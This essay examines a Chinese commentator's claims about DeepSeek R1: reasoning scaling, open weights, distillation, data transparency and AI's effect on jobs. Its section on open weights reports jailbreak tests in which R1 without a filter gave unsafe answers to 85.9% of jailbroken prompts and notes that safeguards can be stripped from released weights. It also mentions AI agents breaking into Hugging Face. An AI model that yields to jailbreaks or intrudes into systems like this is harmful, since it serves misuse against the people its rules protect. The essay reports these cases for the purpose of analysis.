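Li anticipated this line of thought in an imagined reply from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic. In the reply, they argue that a week of computation would be worthwhile for an extremely hard problem, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis or designing a new aerospace vehicle, if human teams needed decades. Li objected that nobody had come close to showing that language models could solve such problems, and that extreme cases are too unusual to serve as data points for a sustainable scaling law.

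The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one particular line. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, so the hypothesis, if true, would tightly limit how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a research version of its model Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

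On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. A day later, after several independent checkers had accepted the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

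In an account that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes a partnership. He chose the two ideas to combine and steered the work to the right setting, and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the argument descends from an older proof of a related result, which relied on polynomials with repeated zeros. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, and Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for imitating one. He also says that he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the proof and that a prose draft ran past 250,000 pages.

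Li's objection about feasibility has therefore been answered, with the example he chose. It was reasonable in February 2025, when the evidence came mostly from school competitions. His objection about scaling laws holds up better. Placing the proof on a curve requires knowing how much computation it took, and as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out, Alpöge hasn't disclosed that. The failure in August and the success in November also shouldn't be treated as two points on the same curve. Alpöge's timeline begins with a mathematical result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so the later work had new ideas to draw on, as well as an expert guiding it.

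The word "extreme" fits less well now, however. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, an internal OpenAI model had already settled another of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems, on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluids. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes's comparison between Alpöge's months of guided work and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Hundreds of results amount to a pattern, at least in mathematics. But mathematics is an unusually favorable case because a computer can check the finished proof, while no equivalent of Lean can certify a new aerospace vehicle, the other example in the imagined reply.

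The Epoch Capabilities Index is a better guide to the trend beyond mathematics than any single feat. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, the month of o1's preview. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, ahead of that trend. Reasoning models clearly didn't stall soon after Li wrote. But the index doesn't separate out the effect of longer reasoning, and companies also improved their base models and expanded reinforcement learning over those two years.

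## What DeepSeek's openness meant for China and for other developers

Li doubted that longer reasoning would keep improving results, but he was delighted that more teams could now build reasoning models. In the interview, he said that DeepSeek's greatest achievement was "making everything about LLMs transparent". DeepSeek published R1's weights and a detailed paper on its training, and it let users read the model's chains of thought. OpenAI had kept nearly all of this private for o1. Li compared the effect to piercing a paper window, after which everyone could see a way through.

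### What other developers got

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with R1's weights and the right hardware can run the model, study it and train it further, without sending DeepSeek any data. The hardware is an obstacle, though. Guo and colleagues' instructions for running R1 are for 16 of Nvidia's H800 data-centre chips. The instructions are in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of their paper that *Nature* published in September 2025.

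DeepSeek therefore also released six smaller models. It made them by fine-tuning open models from Alibaba and Meta on 800,000 of R1's responses. Training one model on another's outputs in this way is called distillation. The smallest scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, while GPT-4o scored 9.3%. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about new models, mentions someone who ran a later distilled version on an iPhone. Its reasoning took too long for it to be of much use, and the phone became very hot.

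Li advised programmers to reproduce the R1-Zero experiment. They wouldn't get a model as capable as R1, but they would see that a model can learn reasoning from final answers. His interviewer had heard of teams doing this for tens of dollars.

The best-known example is TinyZero, which Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, released within days of R1. They used a number game called Countdown. Given 4, 6 and 25 and a target of 154, for instance, the player has to find 25 × 6 + 4. A program can create as many of these puzzles as needed and check any answer at once. Pan and colleagues took a base model with 3 billion parameters and rewarded it only for correct solutions. At first it guessed, but it learned to try combinations, check them and revise them. The team put the cost at under $30. A model with 0.5 billion parameters kept guessing, while those with 1.5 billion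 or more learned to search.

This supports Li's main claim, but a model that is good at Countdown isn't a general reasoner. DeepSeek put the cost of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at about $202,000, excluding the base model. In DeepSeek's early attempts with smaller models, of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, Guo and colleagues got no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer.

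DeepSeek also compared the two routes on a model with 32 billion parameters. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0% on AIME. When DeepSeek instead fine-tuned the same base model on R1's responses, it scored 72.6%. So reproducing R1-Zero is a good way to understand the method, but a team that just wants a strong small model would do better to fine-tune one on R1's responses.

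Li also hoped that reinforcement learning would help in specialist fields. In his experience, even the best general models are right only 60–70% of the time on a particular business task, and a company needs at least 80–85% to launch anything valuable. Fine-tuning on examples from the field used to be the only way to reach that level. Reinforcement learning now offered another way, though it needed much more computing power, as his programmer friends had found.

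He did not mention that a field also needs answers that somebody can check. Guo and colleagues found that a language model could reliably compare a short answer with a known correct one, but that this worked less well for long pieces of writing. By that standard, assigning billing codes to medical procedures is a promising task, much more so than drafting legal arguments.

The method spread. Willison quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who wrote in December 2025 that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards had become the main new stage of training that year.

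### A follower with a huge audience

Li calls R1 a follower, since o1 came first, and finds it "truly miraculous" that a follower could have such an effect. He ranks its impact second only to ChatGPT's, and perhaps above that of GPT-4o or OpenAI's video model, Sora. He attributes this partly to access, since many people in China had wanted to use GPT, Claude or Gemini but couldn't reach them, and R1 had no such restrictions.

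Li's figure of hundreds of millions of users in a week is much too high, or at least he had no good basis for it. Wu (2025), in *DeepSeek引发的AI创新和开源生态发展的思考* ("Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development"), gives 16 million downloads in the DeepSeek app's first 18 days, compared with 9 million in ChatGPT's first month. ChatGPT had no phone app for its first six months, so the second figure presumably refers to the app's first month. Downloads leave out people who used DeepSeek's website, or R1 through another company's service, but 16 million is still far below hundreds of millions. Wu's figures do support Li's broader point about speed, since people downloaded DeepSeek's app at about three times the daily rate of ChatGPT's.

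Li also points to R1's writing. Most people don't care much about mathematics or code, he says, but they were excited to find that R1 could write classical Chinese poetry and imitate Lu Xun, an early twentieth-century writer famous for his biting satire. Classical verse has to follow tonal patterns as well as rhyme, and earlier models often missed a rhyme or dropped a character from a line. Li attributes the improvement to better Chinese data and to DeepSeek's success in extending its chain of thought from science to literature.

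A chain of thought could help with a strict verse form, because the model can draft a line, count the characters and try again. But reasoning training alone doesn't seem to make a model write well. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another model judges responses to general requests, R1-Zero won 24.7% of its comparisons, while DeepSeek-V3 won 70.0% and R1 won 87.6%. This suggests that R1's writing benefited a lot from the fine-tuning and preference training that R1-Zero didn't have, although the test isn't about Chinese poetry.

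Afra reports in *DeepSeek and Destiny* that the most popular use of R1 on Chinese social media was fortune-telling from a person's time of birth. People also saw R1 as a good sign for China's future. The creator of the hit game *Black Myth: Wukong* called it an achievement on the level of "national destiny", and feng shui masters visited the family home of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. One reader living in China replied that they had seen little of this optimism, so the mood may have been strongest online and among people in technology.

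### A Chinese path?

Wu, a deputy director of the Institute of Software at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, agrees with Li about openness but sees a national purpose in it. He argues that China can use clever software to make up for its limited access to advanced chips, then release that software openly so that it spreads quickly. As evidence of how much software matters, he cites an experiment in which better programming cut the time for one large matrix multiplication from about seven hours to 0.41 seconds. The slow version was in plain Python, which nobody would use for serious AI training, so DeepSeek could never have found savings on that scale. His point about distribution is stronger, because R1's open weights let Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon adapt their hardware to it, which they couldn't do with OpenAI's closed models.

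Wu also worries that this path depends on American platforms and software. DeepSeek published its work on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and on Hugging Face, the most popular site for sharing models. It relied on PyTorch, a toolkit that Wu says Meta controls, and on Nvidia's CUDA software. He wants Chinese alternatives to all of these, though he says the aim should be more choice for everyone, not a closed national system.

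ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* also questions whether the openness could last. DeepSeek had no plan to make money soon, and Robin Li, founder of the Chinese search company Baidu, had dismissed open source as "a kind of IQ tax". The Chinese government supported open-source software, but it might reconsider once a downloaded model could help one person shut off a city's electricity. The article ends with a poem that R1 wrote about its own future. R1 had at first refused to discuss the article, so ChinaTalk's Jordan gave it a summary written by ChatGPT.

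### What DeepSeek kept back

"Everything" was an exaggeration. Guo and colleagues say they released the weights, code for running the model, usage guidelines and a sample of the data. They don't list the training code or the full training data.

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from December 2025, gives DeepSeek 4 out of 15 points for disclosing where its data came from and how it processed that data. A company earns a point for each specific fact it discloses. DeepSeek earned two for explaining its use of model-generated data and two for describing its filtering in general terms. It missed the points for naming its main public datasets, its web crawler, its licensed sources and the people who annotated its data. Someone had asked on GitHub for the crawler's name and received no reply.

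Stanford CRFM also quotes two statements by DeepSeek that are hard to reconcile. In the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model only on web pages and e-books. Elsewhere it says it licenses private data from other firms. The statements may refer to different models or stages of training, but an outsider can't tell.

A researcher in AI governance made a similar complaint about the *Nature* paper in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, published on Springer Nature Communities. The researcher compares the missing information to unnamed reagents in a chemistry experiment. For example, the supplement gives the number of mathematics problems but not their exact origins or copyright status.

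This is a fair objection to Li's wording, and it matters a great deal to anyone whose work DeepSeek may have used. It weakens his argument less, because although nobody could rebuild R1 exactly from what DeepSeek published, Pan and colleagues didn't need its data to show that the method worked.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A company can correct or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall published weights, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this risk of misuse, and their tests show why it matters.

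They wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm, from discrimination to cybercrime, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. Then they combined the questions with a collection of 2,232 jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table gives the percentage that it considered unsafe:

| Model | Direct questions | With jailbreaks |
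|---|---|---|
| R1 without DeepSeek's filter | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| R1 with the filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the filter | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 |

The filter is separate from R1. It checks the user's question for suspicious words and, if it finds any, uses DeepSeek-V3 to decide whether to withdraw the answer. Under jailbreaks it worked mostly by refusing, and the system rejected 87.3% of the requests. But the filter runs on DeepSeek's service and doesn't come with the weights. Guo and colleagues advise other developers to build a similar one, which is sensible advice for an honest company, but a malicious user can run the weights without a filter.

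The comparison is a little unfair to R1, because the American models' results reflect any filters their owners had added. "Unsafe" is also a broad label. On a separate public test, R1 did badly partly because it would write out copyrighted song lyrics. The 85.9% figure measures how easily people could get R1 to break the rules, not how much harm its answers would enable. The critic of the *Nature* paper objects that these tests were static, while real attackers adapt. That also applies to the jailbreaks, which came from a fixed collection.

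In his two texts, Li never discusses what a malicious user might do with open weights. He does mention safety as one of the practical considerations behind R1, and he notes that Sutskever's main worry is the safety of superintelligence.

Supporters of open release reply that it lets outsiders find problems. For example, independent researchers could study R1's invented facts and overlong reasoning using chains of thought that OpenAI would have hidden. Open models can also help defenders. 字母榜's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026) recounts that when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, safety restrictions stopped some closed tools from helping with the investigation. The company's team instead ran GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. This account comes from an alliance of companies that promotes open models, but the problem it describes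 is real.

Scrutiny can reveal a dangerous weakness in an open model, but it doesn't make it possible to fix every copy, so the case for releasing a model depends on what it can do. According to 字母榜, Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepts that ordinary open models benefit the public, but thinks the safeguards on the strongest ones are unlikely to survive release. R1 probably belonged to the safer group. Releasing a much more capable model that was as easy to jailbreak would be harder to justify.

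### V4 and the argument over copying

DeepSeek has mostly kept its models open. In April 2026, it released previews of V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash with open weights and a technical report (DeepSeek, 2026). An updated V4-Flash followed on the same terms in July. In August, DeepSeek launched the finished V4-Pro on its app, website and paid programming interface, but unlike the preview's announcement, this one has no link to the weights (DeepSeek, 2026). The Flash line has more clearly stayed open. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) report that DeepSeek released two versions of V4.1-Flash that autumn, and that the October version has the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. DeepSeek also published the software it uses to run its models efficiently, which Brand and Lambert consider one of the bigger open releases of the previous few months.

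ChinaTalk's worry about money now looks less serious. Brand and Lambert cite estimates that up to 90% of what DeepSeek charges for its models' output is gross profit, even though anyone can run its open models. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) reports that DeepSeek was raising money and increasing prices while trying to catch up with Chinese rivals.

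The worry about governments was better founded. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed that companies get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Open-source technology would get automatic approval, but Brand and Lambert point out that the government could later use the same system to restrict it. The US Department of Homeland Security moved to keep DeepSeek and its models out of federal civilian purchasing.

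By July 2026, according to 字母榜, OpenAI and Anthropic had warned US policymakers that Chinese companies might be querying American models on a large scale without permission and training cheaper models on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies responded with an open letter against restricting open models too early. They didn't want the dispute about distillation to lead to general limits on open weights. OpenAI signed a few days later, but Anthropic hadn't signed by 27 July, and Amodei still wanted action against industrial-scale distillation.

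Distillation is a standard technique, and DeepSeek used it openly to make smaller models from R1. But R1 was DeepSeek's own model, and DeepSeek let others distill it too, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

The evidence on whether R1 itself learned from OpenAI's outputs is mixed. Guo and colleagues say they didn't deliberately add any in the final phase of the base model's pre-training, although some got in through ordinary web pages. They also tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model released in August 2024, before anyone outside OpenAI could have copied o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version. This shows that the method doesn't depend on copying o1, but it doesn't show what was in all of DeepSeek's data.

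The dispute also makes OpenAI's secrecy look less like the "mystique" Li complained about. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding o1's full chains of thought, and R1's distilled models show how much a rival can gain by training on them.

### Half of all work

Li expected cheaper, more open models to bring a boom in applications, though in February 2025 he thought no AI application yet mattered to daily life as much as China's delivery and ride-hailing apps. In the long run, he expects AI to replace people in both intellectual and physical work. By his own definition, artificial general intelligence (AGI) will have arrived when AI can replace 50% of human work, and superintelligence when it can replace 90%. He imagines that once AI reaches the 50% mark, half of society could live decently on something like a universal basic income.

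Li calls these definitions verifiable, but they depend on a fixed list of jobs. About 40% of American workers worked in farming in 1900 and fewer than 2% do today, largely because of machines. Measured against the work of an earlier century, technology may have passed his 50% mark long before language models existed.

Economists usually reply to predictions like Li's by pointing out that people found other work as farming shrank. David Autor and colleagues, in *New Frontiers* (2024), estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that didn't exist in 1940. Li rejects the comparison, arguing that any new job will also consist of human labour, so AI will soon take it over too. The history of farming can't settle this, because tractors couldn't learn the jobs that farm workers moved into.

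Economists have another answer, which doesn't require people to be better than AI at anything. If computing power is scarce, its owners will use it where it earns the most and pay people to do the rest. That would preserve jobs but not necessarily good wages. If a machine can tend a garden for $5 an hour, few customers will pay a human gardener much more. Many people would still need the kind of income support that Li has in mind.
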